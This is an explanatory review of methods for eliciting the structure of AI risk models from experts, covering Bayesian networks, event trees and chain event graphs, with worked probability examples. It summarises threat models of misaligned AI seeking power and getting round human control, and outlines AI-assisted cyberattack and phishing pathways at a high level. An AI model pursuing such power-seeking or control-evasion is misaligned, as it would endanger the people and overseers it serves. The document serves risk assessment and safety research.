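# Eliciting the structure of AI risk models from experts: Bayesian networks and chain event graphs

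## Risk models, dependence and the case for asking about structure first

A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, in a form that can include probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to nuclear and aerospace engineering, and especially to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. That study's analysts broke a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole accident. Regulators now want something similar for advanced AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term.

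The AI catastrophes that worry regulators have not happened, so there are few records to count, and much of an AI risk model has to come from experts. One way to question them is structural elicitation, in which a facilitator asks what depends on what, and in which circumstances, before asking for any probabilities, and turns the answers into a graph. The graph is usually a Bayesian network. A less familiar option is the chain event graph, which condenses a tree of possible events by merging points after which the same events can follow with the same probabilities.

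### Structure and numbers

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building, which lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, and risk estimation, which attaches likelihoods and severities to those steps. A hazard is the source of a risk, and harm is the bad outcome it can lead to. In AI, the hazard is often a capability, property or tendency of a model, according to the glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

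The structure of a risk model consists of its events and conditions, their order, and the claims about which of them depend on which others. For example, the claim that an attack's success depends on the attacker's skill is part of the structure. The probability that a skilled attacker succeeds, say three in ten, can be used only if the model includes skill. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that without a coherent scenario, an analyst cannot define the relationships between events from which conditional probabilities follow.

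### Two kinds of independence

Much of a model's structure consists of claims that something does not matter. Take two colleagues, Anna and Ben, who ride the same train to work. News that Anna is late makes it more probable that Ben is late too, since a delayed train would hold up both of them. But a person who already knows how the train ran learns nothing more about Ben by hearing about Anna (provided that they share no other cause of lateness). Ben's lateness is then conditionally independent of Anna's, given the train. With X for Ben, Y for Anna and Z for the train:

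P(x | y, z) = P(x | z)

The left side is the probability of x for someone who knows both y and z, and the right side is the probability for someone who knows only z. Conditional independence requires the two sides to be equal for all values of the three variables, except combinations of y and z that cannot occur.

Some conditional independences hold only for some values of the conditioning variable. Suppose Clara drives to work on some days and takes the train on others, and traffic jams affect her arrival time only when she drives. If X is her lateness, Y the state of the roads and Z her means of travel, the equality above holds for z = train but not for z = car. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013) formally defined and named this weaker relation in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*.

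Experts can answer questions about dependence without knowing the notation. A facilitator can ask, "If you know how Clara travelled, would knowing the road conditions also help you predict whether she will be late?" The answer "only if she drove" reveals a context-specific independence, because her lateness doesn't depend on the roads if she travelled another way.

### Bayesian networks, probability tables and event trees

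A Bayesian network is a graph of variables joined by arrows, without cycles. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Once the parents' values are known, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph except its own descendants, the variables that lie downstream of it. It follows that the probability of any complete combination of values is a product with one factor per variable:

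P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Wilkerson and Smith (2018), in *Customised Structural Elicitation*, work through a network about hunger in American neighbourhoods. Disposable income (i) affects government benefits (b), income and benefits both affect food insecurity (f), and food insecurity affects long-term health (h). The joint probability of the four variables is therefore P(i) × P(b | i) × P(f | i, b) × P(h | f). Leaving out an arrow from income directly to health means assuming that, once a neighbourhood's level of food insecurity is known, its income doesn't help predict its health. If each variable had just two values, an expert would have to supply 15 separate probabilities without any such assumptions. The network reduces this to nine, but the reduction is valid only if the assumptions behind the missing arrows are correct.

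Each factor in the product comes from a conditional probability table, which lists a variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Here is one for Clara, with invented figures.

| How Clara travels | Roads | Probability that she is late |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Clear | 0.10 |
| Train | Jammed | 0.10 |
| Car | Clear | 0.05 |
| Car | Jammed | 0.40 |

The graph for this table has two arrows into lateness, one from travel and one from the roads. The arrows don't show that the roads are irrelevant on train days, which is visible only in the table's repeated 0.10. Each further two-valued parent doubles the number of rows, so a table can end up with many repeated entries. Boutilier and colleagues describe a variable with three two-valued parents, which needs eight rows in an ordinary table. In their example, one value of one parent makes the other two irrelevant, so five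 different entries are enough.

An event tree is a branching diagram of what can happen next at each point of a process. Touzet and colleagues sketch one that starts when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, an AI model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree first branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks. If someone does, it branches on whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they do not, on whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The tree has four endings, because a path stops early if nobody adapts the model or if defences detect the method. An analyst finds the probability of an ending by multiplying the probabilities along the branches that lead to it. Each of these probabilities is conditional on everything earlier on the path.

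### What a wrong structure does to right numbers

Suppose a harm requires four steps to succeed one after another, and an expert correctly puts the probability of each step at 0.5. If the steps are independent, the probability that all four succeed is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

Now suppose that a hidden factor lies behind all the steps, for instance the general competence of the attackers. When they are competent each step succeeds with probability 0.9, when they are not it succeeds with probability 0.1, and the two cases are equally likely. Any single step still has probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the expert's four numbers remain correct. The probability of all four successes, however, is

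0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.5 × 0.6561 + 0.5 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.328

which is more than five times the first answer. Closer study of the separate steps would not expose the error, since there is nothing wrong with the four numbers. The trouble is that they answer the wrong question. Success at the first step is evidence that the attackers are competent, and it raises the probability of the second.

| Step | Probability taken alone | Probability if all earlier steps succeeded |
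|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.0625 | 0.328 |

A facilitator who believes the steps are independent will ask for the values in the middle column. One who has found out about the hidden factor will ask for the values in the right-hand column or, more simply, ask about each step once for competent attackers and once for the others.

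The figures 0.9 and 0.1 represent a strong common factor. With 0.7 and 0.3, the result is about 0.124, still double the probability under independence. Dependence can also lower the estimate. If the harm needs only one success out of four, the probability is 0.9375 under independence and 0.672 with the strong hidden factor, so an analyst who assumes independence overstates the risk.

Such common factors are easy to imagine in AI. Jackson and colleagues note that capabilities tend to be correlated. For example, a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Yet they report that most current AI risk models assume that parameters are independent, which they say is rarely justified.

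### The argument for asking about structure first

Wilkerson and Smith argue for asking about structure first because experts' structural beliefs are typically "much more securely held" than their numerical ones, and because eliciting probabilities is slow and expensive. If a team collects the numbers first and then finds the structure wrong, much of that time and money is wasted.

People who have built networks with experts tend to agree that experts can describe structure more easily than probabilities. Ng and Abramson (2013) write in *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* that most experts can easily say where the arrows go, but that settling the conditional probabilities is difficult and slow. Druzdzel and van der Gaag (2013) point out in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks* that an expert may be certain that one thing makes another more likely, and may even have rough bounds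 on the strength of the effect, without being able to give an exact figure. The clinicians who helped to draw the graph in *Urinary tract infections in children* (2022) found many of its causal links intuitive and uncontroversial.

All of this evidence is testimony from practitioners, though, and most of it comes from medicine. The urinary-tract links were easy to elicit because they joined clear, often visible events in an obvious order. Experts on AI misuse have seen far fewer complete sequences from capability to harm, so the advantage of eliciting structure rather than numbers may be smaller in their field.

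The evidence on how much of the experts' time each stage takes is less one-sided than the argument suggests. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus, which required almost 3,000 probabilities from two oncologists. The team tried standard elicitation methods on and off for over a year and failed. It then devised a faster method, which put each question in plain words beside a scale marked in both words and figures, and collected 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. The main part of the network needed a thousand or so probabilities, which took two months of fortnightly two-hour interviews. Building the graph had taken about two years, with a two-hour interview every two or three weeks. The experts therefore spent something like 70 to 100 hours on the structure and, once the method worked,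 roughly ten on those thousand probabilities.

Structure is therefore not the easy part to elicit, but mistakes in it still spread to the probabilities, which is a reason to ask about it first. One variable in the oesophagus network, the result of an ultrasound examination, needed 80 probabilities. If the oncologists had later remembered another influence on it with two possible values, the table would have grown to 160 entries, and the 80 probabilities they had already given would not have distinguished between those values. Jackson and colleagues similarly warn that structural choices in AI risk models are hard to revisit once modellers have made them.

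Leaving something out of a model can also harm people. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Burgman, Layman and French, 2021) gives an example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when British modellers advised "cocooning" vulnerable people. Their models left out the agency staff who worked in several care homes and could carry the virus between them. More than 20,000 people in care homes died. It is unknown how many of those deaths a better model would have prevented, but one of the modellers said afterwards that plenty of people could have described the connection if anyone had asked.

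The probabilities still matter. Ng and Abramson tested Pathfinder, a network for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, on 60 cases with known answers. With the expert's own probabilities, it ranked the right disease first in 98.3% of cases. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of only 0.005 to the conditional probabilities, the figure fell to 90.0%, and with a standard deviation of 0.1 it fell to 61.0%. The network was useless when they kept the same arrows but made the probabilities entirely random.

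Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013), in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, found the opposite in networks for liver and bile diseases, where even large errors did only modest damage. They attribute this partly to plentiful evidence about a patient, which drives the probability of a disease close to zero or one, where noise hardly changes it. The finding offers little reassurance for AI risk, because the evidence is thin and the decision-maker wants to know the probability itself.

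### When experts do not know the structure either

However, experts may be no more reliable about structure than about numbers. Burgman and colleagues argue that the biases that distort probability judgements, such as overconfidence and reliance on whatever comes easily to mind, may also distort the choice of structure. They cite a test in which thirteen research groups received the same data on fallout from Chernobyl and estimated how much radioactive caesium people had absorbed. The groups' predictions differed, and one group's estimate for 1989 was too low because it wrongly assumed that farmers would till the soil, which would have left less caesium available to crops.

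People find independence especially hard to judge. In *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025), subjects who knew whether a common cause was present judged the probability of one of its effects. The state of the other effect should have made no difference, but they generally gave a higher probability when it was present and a lower one when it was absent, as if Anna's lateness were still a sign of Ben's after the train had arrived on time. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* (2024) cites many earlier experiments that found the same error.

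People can learn a structure and then give numbers that contradict it. This is a reason to settle the structure separately and require the numbers to fit it, but it is equally a reason to doubt whether an expert who answers "irrelevant" understands what that answer implies. Domain experts usually have no training in networks or causal inference, and *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks* (2023) recommends that a specialist modeller help them express their knowledge in the right terms.

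A related objection is that experts sometimes discover the structure only while they are giving numbers. Wilkerson and Smith themselves give the best example. They draw a Bayesian network of how Americans apply for food assistance, suppose that the experts have approved its independences, and begin to fill in the tables. One entry is the probability that an application succeeds given that the person decided not to apply, which makes no sense, but the questions about irrelevance had not revealed the problem. In the oesophagus project, the oncologists made a helpful discovery while giving probabilities for how deeply a tumour had grown. They remarked that patients with ulcerating tumours were 10% worse off than patients with otherwise similar polypoid ones. Two years of work on the graph had not revealed this regularity, which linked whole sets of probabilities.

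But a team can alternate between the two steps. Burgman and colleagues recommend this kind of loop, in which analysts show experts the consequences of what they have said, and either side may then revise the structure. Rough numbers are good enough for the early rounds. Van der Gaag and colleagues told their oncologists this, and planned to refine only the probabilities that most affected the results. Some of the discoveries do not require numbers. A facilitator who read the rows of each table aloud before asking for any probability would have caught the application that nobody made.

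On this view, each round still starts with structure, but what the experts say about the numbers can lead them to revise it. Further rounds with the same experts will not reveal a connection that none of them knows about, which is why the pandemic modellers needed to talk to someone who ran a care home.

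## How existing AI risk models got their structure

The people who built the best-known AI risk models mostly chose the structure themselves. They took it from the literature, from a template used in another field, or from their own reasoning, and later brought in experts to check it or supply numbers.

### A chain of premises and a map of the debate

In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe (one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) by 2070. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

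| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI that plans and pursues goals becomes feasible and affordable | 0.65 |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 0.80 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 0.40 |
| Some of these systems seek power in very damaging ways | 0.65 |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 0.40 |
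| The result is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.05 |

Pilditch, in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, objects that such a chain implies a single path of cause and effect. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't require one, because each is conditional on the earlier premises being true, however those premises are related. But these probabilities are hard to judge. Someone estimating the fourth has to consider everything the truth of the first three premises would suggest about background conditions, such as how careful developers are, and the chain doesn't show those conditions. The chain also covers only one route to catastrophe.

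Members of the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project reviewed the literature and consulted experts to map the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate about catastrophic AI risk. Their 2022 report presents the map, with links showing how these hypotheses and disagreements bear on one another. They also began building a software version that could take probabilities as inputs, but they did not publish an overall estimate of the risk.

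### Pilditch's network

Pilditch built a complete Bayesian network for a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. The network was an entry for a prize from the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Pilditch specialises in modelling inference and claims no expertise in AI, so the structure is one modeller's reading of other people's arguments.

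The organising idea comes from criminal law. To cause a catastrophe, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need the means (enough power), a motive (a misaligned goal) and an opportunity (a way round human control). Someone must also have built it, and people's incentives affect whether they build and deploy it. These five conditions are the parents of the final variable, catastrophe. Behind them are five variables without parents, which have the following central probabilities for 2070:

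- AGI is feasible and affordable: 65%
- a viable design exists: 65%
- the people deploying the AGI cannot see its dangerous features: 50%
- they do not understand the system they are putting it into: 40%
- that system would give an AGI the levers for a catastrophe: 20%

A simulation ran the network 10,000 times for each year, varying the inputs around their central values. It gave a 1.68% probability of catastrophe by 2070, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points, and 6.53% by 2100. If someone has built an AGI by 2070, the probability of catastrophe by that year is 5.32%. The arrows stayed the same in every run, so the standard deviation reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the network's structure.

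### Structure and inconsistent inputs

Pilditch introduces the network with a toy case, which is supposed to show how leaving out a parent distorts an estimate. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is feasible, and an 80% chance that someone builds it if it is. The probability that someone builds it is then

0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

Pilditch now adds a second parent, whether people have an incentive to build AGI, with a probability of 60%. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without. The answer falls to about 17%:

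0.30 × (0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05) = 0.30 × 0.56 = 0.168

The larger network's estimate is 7.2 points lower than the simpler calculation's only because its inputs imply a 56% probability that someone builds a feasible AGI, whereas the simpler calculation used 80%. Pilditch, however, concludes that the simpler calculation overestimated the probability because it ignored incentives. If the probability of an incentive were 88% instead of 60%, the larger network would also give 24%. In general, adding a hidden parent to the graph does not change an estimate that already averages correctly over it.

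Pilditch could fairly reply that thinking about incentives separately might make a person realise that 80% was too high. That would be a good reason to ask about incentives, but the person could just as well have raised the estimate.

Structure does change the answer when a modeller multiplies separate probabilities for events that share a cause. Pilditch's full network contains an example. A catastrophe requires four conditions, and all four require a viable AGI design. With the central inputs for 2070, the tables give these probabilities:

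| Condition | Probability by 2070 |
|---|---|
| The AGI design has misaligned goals | 0.442 |
| It can get round human control | 0.442 |
| It has enough power for a catastrophe | 0.130 |
| Someone has built it | 0.322 |
| All four, if they were independent | 0.008 |
| All four, according to the network | 0.027 |

Anyone who treated the conditions as independent would get less than a third of the network's figure. Here, ignoring the structure makes the risk look smaller, whereas in the toy case the simpler calculation gave the larger number. (After the effect of incentives on deployment, the 0.027 becomes a probability of catastrophe of about 1.6%, close to the simulation's 1.68%.)

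The tables also contain information that the arrows do not show. Of the 32 rows in the table for catastrophe, 30 are zero, because the catastrophe cannot happen if any of the four conditions is missing. The table for incentives contains a context-specific independence. The eight of its 16 rows in which the AGI's dangerous features are hidden all have the same entry, 80%, because dangers that people cannot see do not deter them. The network also assigns a probability to misaligned goals even where nobody builds the AGI, much as the food-assistance network required a probability of success for applications that nobody had made.

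### SaferAI's template for cyberattacks

The most detailed current models come from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 it published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* together with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine models.

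The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Break each one into parts.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Pick indicators of AI capability, such as scores on benchmark tests.
5. Ask experts how each part of the scenario changes as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the estimates by repeated random sampling.

The first two steps determine almost all of the structure. To choose scenarios, the team combines types of attacker, target and attack. Its example lists yield 560 combinations, which it narrows down by asking which are plausible, which have happened before and where AI would help most. For the cyber models, the team chose nine scenarios over several rounds with four cybersecurity experts. It acknowledges that its selection favours kinds of attack that are already common.

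Every scenario then follows the same template:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The team breaks down the probability of success by working backwards from a successful attack to the steps it requires, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. Steps combine through "gates". If an attacker must get into a network and then run malicious code, both steps have to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. But if the attacker can try to get in both by tricking an employee and by exploiting a software flaw, only one attempt has to succeed. If these two routes work independently with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of getting in is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44.

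A third gate covers choices that exclude each other. For example, an attacker may smuggle data out through covert network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but trying one rules out the other because of the risk of exposure. With the same two probabilities and an equal chance of choosing each route, the result would be 0.25.

Narrow steps are easier for experts to estimate than broad ones, and benchmarks fit them better. But a detailed breakdown leaves out any route that nobody has written down, whereas an expert judging a broad step, such as gaining access to a network, can allow for it. Modellers often add a small "leak" probability for such routes. SaferAI's team set it to zero for simplicity and does not claim to have included every path.

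The team avoids steps where "different outcomes at a node would lead to different attack paths". This rule keeps the risk models manageable, but it removes the kind of branching that event trees show well, which matters when choosing between networks and trees. A developer's release decision is probably such a step, because stealing a private AI model is a different task from getting past the safeguards on a public one. SaferAI's risk models do not include that decision, and the experts estimate what attackers could do assuming the AI model is available to them.

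### Dependence in SaferAI's models

SaferAI's models treat some steps of an attack as dependent on others. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, and experts give their estimates for a stated level of AI capability. The method also allows a common parent, such as the attacker's skill, to influence several steps.

But the models leave out any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, even though the team expects more people to try when success is likelier. Suppose two cases are equally likely: 10 attackers who each succeed with probability 0.1, or 30 who each succeed with probability 0.3. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second, an average of 5. Multiplying the average number of attackers, 20, by the average probability, 0.2, gives only 4.

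The missing link also affects how to read the results. Murray and colleagues report that AI increases risk through all four factors in the template, and that no single factor is key across the scenarios. But if a higher probability of success attracts more attackers, some of the increase attributed to the number of attackers is an indirect effect of that higher probability.

Nine experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models simulating experts produced a large number of estimates. In seven of the nine risk models, the estimated risk is higher with the AI systems available at the time of the study than without AI. The estimates are significantly higher still for AI that can reliably solve every task in the two benchmarks. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage.

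Experts therefore had some say in the structure, mainly in the choice of scenarios. For each model, one expert also reviewed the estimates of risk without AI. To test this kind of review, the team sent an expert twelve probabilities, three of which had been falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and the planted errors were in the numbers, so reviewers might still overlook a structural error such as a missing arrow.

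### Pathways chosen by the assessor

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the structure to the assessor. Its framework provides a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and of the areas of life in which the system could do harm. The assessor uses the taxonomy to look for hazards, then traces pathways forwards from features of the system to harms and backwards from harms to the features that could enable them.

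The framework asks for likelihood and severity in broad bands, which can span an order of magnitude, and combines the results in a report card for the system. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, it suggests this formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Like Carlsmith's chain, this formula does not assume that the three events are independent. It is easy to use, but the assessor has to average over many things it leaves out. The probability of misuse, for instance, depends on who can get access to the AI system and what safeguards it has. The uncertainty can also build up quickly. If an assessor can only narrow each factor to a tenfold range, the highest possible product is a thousand times the lowest.

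Wisakanto and colleagues also raise a problem for every method in this field. Engineers can list the ways a power grid's components fail, but an AI system may fail in ways that no standard diagram of events includes. Working backwards from harms may reveal some of these failures, provided that someone thinks of them. A systematic search can also help, but SaferAI's team points out that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

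### The Berkeley proposal

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes intolerable. Their paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticises AI companies' current thresholds for relying on yes-or-no cut-offs and vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They would instead break a threshold into measurable variables and calculate the probability that an AI system crosses it.

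Of the current proposals, this one separates structure from numbers most clearly. The team describes choosing the variables, their possible values and the arrows as "a distinct step separate from assigning values". They say that the arrows can come from data or from experts, and refer readers to a textbook for the methods. They do not explain what to ask an expert or how to turn the answers into arrows.

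The team's worked example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. The variables, which come from a literature review, include the realism of AI-written messages, the targeting of victims, automation and the volume of attacks. An illustrative network links some of the attackers' advantages and the defenders' measures, such as email filters, to whether an employee opens a malicious email. The paper does not give an overall probability of crossing the threshold.

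The team's evidence shows why the arrows need separate attention. Phishing attacks rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. Those figures could inform a variable for the volume of attacks, but they provide little evidence about the arrow from AI to volume, because much else changed over those five years and ChatGPT appeared only about halfway through.

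In an experiment the team cites, 54% of targets clicked on largely automated AI phishing, about the same as for phishing by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. If that pattern holds more widely, AI greatly improves a novice's chances of success but makes little difference to an expert's. An arrow from AI to success in a Bayesian network would not show that the effect would disappear for experts.

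The team recognises that Bayesian networks whose variables have only two values, success and failure, leave out partial successes, and that someone has to keep reviewing a network's structure as well as its numbers. Jackson and colleagues add in their workshop paper that a standard network cannot represent feedback loops, such as defenders responding to attackers who then change their methods.

### No agreement on the type of graph

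That workshop paper draws on a meeting of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. Wisakanto and members of the SaferAI and Berkeley teams co-wrote it, so its criticisms of current practice come partly from the people who built the models.

Jackson and colleagues list five candidate structures for AI risk models: fault trees, event trees, chain event graphs, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and an influence diagram adds decisions and their value to a Bayesian network. They report no consensus on which structure suits which class of AI risk, and they warn that results are hard to compare when groups model the same scenario with different structures.

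Most current models assume that their parameters, the quantities that experts estimate, are independent of each other. As Jackson and colleagues point out, five parameters have 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten have 45. Parameters can be correlated even in a model that handles the order of events correctly. For example, an expert may estimate each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, but be unsure how good AI will be at hacking in general. If AI turns out to be better at hacking than the expert expected, several of the estimates will be too low at once.

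SaferAI specifies a benchmark score before asking for estimates, which removes some of this shared uncertainty. It cannot remove uncertainty about what the benchmark does not measure, such as whether skill at set exercises carries over to attacks on real networks.

Modelling dependence among ten steps can take fewer numbers than the count of 45 pairs suggests. Suppose that each step can succeed or fail, and that one factor, either high or low, influences them all. If nothing else connects the steps, the whole model needs only 21 probabilities, one for the factor and two for each step. Whether anything else does connect them is a question about structure to put to experts. Jackson and colleagues caution that adding such factors can backfire if the factors are themselves very uncertain, and they regard the effort of modelling dependence well as a reason to keep models small.

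They do not give an example of an AI risk model that uses a chain event graph, and a brief search did not find one. The search was a single query of one preprint archive, so it cannot establish that no such model exists. None of the six papers it returned was about AI risk. They included *cegpy* (2022), which presents software for building chain event graphs, and *Causal chain event graphs for remedial maintenance* (2022), which applies them to repairs. The works that *cegpy* cites include studies of childhood diabetes, migration and system failure, so an AI risk modeller who wanted to try the method would have examples from other fields to follow.

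## Preparing the elicitation and recording the experts' account

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, advise analysts to define the decision and its objectives before questioning experts, and to turn to experts only where data are missing or unsuitable.

### The decision, the harm and the period

A model that suits one decision may mislead people who use it for another. In Jackson and colleagues' examples, a regulator asking whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold needs a model that is clear around that threshold, and a regulator choosing between precautions needs a model that traces the pathways each precaution acts on.

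The team must also define what counts as harm and how to measure it. California's Senate Bill 53 gives a usable definition based on risks that could contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If the team uses a vague term such as "meaningful uplift" (extra help for attackers), two experts may seem to disagree about causes when they are only interpreting the term differently.

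Even a numerical definition can contain mistakes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, at first classed a financial loss of $10 billion or more as catastrophic. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion after pilot testing showed that it was too low, since some estimates already put current damage above $10 billion. But the category below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion, for example, fit in neither category.

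The period matters because some causes take time to act. An AI developer's security is more or less fixed over a month, but over five years a theft at one company may lead the others to improve their defences. An expert who has five years in mind will therefore describe connections that are unnecessary in a one-year model.

### Choosing the experts

Few people know both AI and a particular field of risk, as Jackson and colleagues' workshop participants noted, so a panel usually has to combine people with different expertise. For AI misuse, it needs people who know AI systems and their safeguards, how attackers work, and how companies and governments make decisions. For accidents, a specialist in how systems fail replaces the specialist in attackers. The expert on institutions is probably the easiest to forget. The pandemic modellers missed a fact about care home staffing that knowledge of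 viruses would not have supplied.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research on expert judgements of safety and concluded that experts plausibly deserve special weight only on well-understood local causal mechanisms. For example, a malware specialist can explain why an attack would fail, but may know no more than anyone else about how a company's board will react to a worrying test result.

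Hanea and colleagues report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations predict how well people judge uncertain facts, and they recommend recruiting a diverse group of experts instead. The survey of 272 experts required two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. This rule selects people who know the field, but it would exclude some who have seen the relevant events first-hand. Wilkerson and Smith describe how the food-assistance model drew on interviews at 73 community organisations in New York State. They count applicants as experts, along with case workers and advocates. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be employees who handle abuse reports at a company that offers access to a model.

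The usual advice is to use four to ten experts and invite a few extra in case some drop out. Hanea and colleagues explain that with fewer than five, one odd answer can distort the average, and that beyond twelve, each additional expert adds very little. However, those findings concern averages of numerical estimates. An eleventh expert who knows of a pathway the other ten missed could change the structure completely, so there is less reason to stop at ten.

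Some of the best-informed people on AI also have a stake in the answer, because they work for a developer or have campaigned against one. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, regard all such motivational biases as hard to correct and mainly recommend using several experts with different points of view. The facilitator and the analyst should have no stake in the result.

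### Separate interviews

The facilitator should interview the experts one at a time before the group meets, so that each account starts from that person's own knowledge. Burgman and colleagues describe a workshop on Australian forest fires where separate accounts did differ. The organisers divided the participants into groups, and each group drew its own diagram of what drives fires. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate. The organisers found comparing the diagrams more useful than agreement would have been, although they later combined them.

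*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a project on a municipality's software that also began with interviews. The researchers questioned municipal staff, drafted a map of the system from the interviews and documents, and then took it to three-hour workshops, held separately for two groups. The participants wrote their changes on large paper copies. A draft saves time, but it also shows people what the facilitator expects to hear. Rae and Alexander cite evidence that experts stay too close to early information and to opinions others have already expressed. It is therefore safer to show a draft only after everyone at the meeting has given their own account.

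The interview should begin with an open request, such as "Tell me how this model could end up contributing to a serious attack." Wilkerson and Smith observe that experts often explain things in stories anyway. The alternative is to list the factors and ask about every pair, which is thorough but, according to Burgman and colleagues, burdensome for the experts. It also tends to produce larger diagrams with many more links. Rae and Alexander give another reason to leave the question open. Domain experts mainly contribute their understanding of how a problem fits together, and a facilitator who arrives with the problem already divided up wastes that understanding.

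An expert's account can start too late in the chain of events. For example, one expert may begin the story of a wildfire with the dry wood on the ground, and another with decades of forest management. The facilitator can keep asking "What had to happen before that?" until the answers go back further than the decision requires.

### From stories to events

Different anecdotes often describe the same event. In one of the food-assistance stories, an office refused to waive an interview for an applicant who had no transport. In another, it refused a working mother of four who could not leave her job. Wilkerson and Smith treat both as one event, the failure to waive an interview. Similarly, an account of a bribed engineer and one of a hacked server may both become "outsiders obtain a copy of the model" if what follows is the same.

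Each event then needs a list of possible outcomes that covers every case without overlapping. Such lists are easy to get wrong. Wilkerson and Smith divide households into regular ones, those whose head is over 65, and those headed by a citizen but with members whose immigration status is uncertain. A household headed by a 70-year-old citizen with such members belongs in two groups. A practical test is to write a dozen short cases, including some awkward ones, and have two people classify them separately. If they disagree on a case, the outcome definitions need more work.

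### Five choices about what to include

Wilkerson and Smith list five matters that a facilitator should keep in mind while the model takes shape.

**Scope** is what the model covers. A model of AI-assisted attacks on power grids can leave out AI's effect on jobs, but it should probably include whether operators can run the grid by hand, because that may determine whether an attack does serious damage. Anecdotes bring out causes that official descriptions miss, but they can also pull a discussion away from its purpose, so the facilitator has to keep generalizing from particular cases.

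**Granularity** is how finely the model divides events. Wilkerson and Smith start with a coarse description and refine it. For example, "the safeguards fail" could later become separate events for clever prompts, stolen accounts and insider help. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns against splitting too far. If "the malware works" already means that it evades detection, a separate step for evading detection counts the same failure twice. Experts judging very narrow steps may also imagine different attacks, so their combined answers do not describe any possible attack.

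**Potential interventions** have to correspond to something in the model. If policymakers want to know what expanding school meals would do, school meals need a variable separate from other benefits. A single event called "attackers gain access to the model" would not help a regulator choose between stronger protection against theft and stronger safeguards on customers' use.

**Context dependence** means that a structure may be right in one setting and wrong in another. In Wilkerson and Smith's model of school breakfasts, which includes only schools with many poor pupils, offering free breakfast to every pupil has no direct effect on test scores. Across all schools, free breakfast for everyone would indicate poverty and help to predict test scores. Similarly, a company's size may be a weak predictor of its risk of theft among the few largest AI developers, but it might be a strong one if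 the model also covered start-ups and university laboratories.

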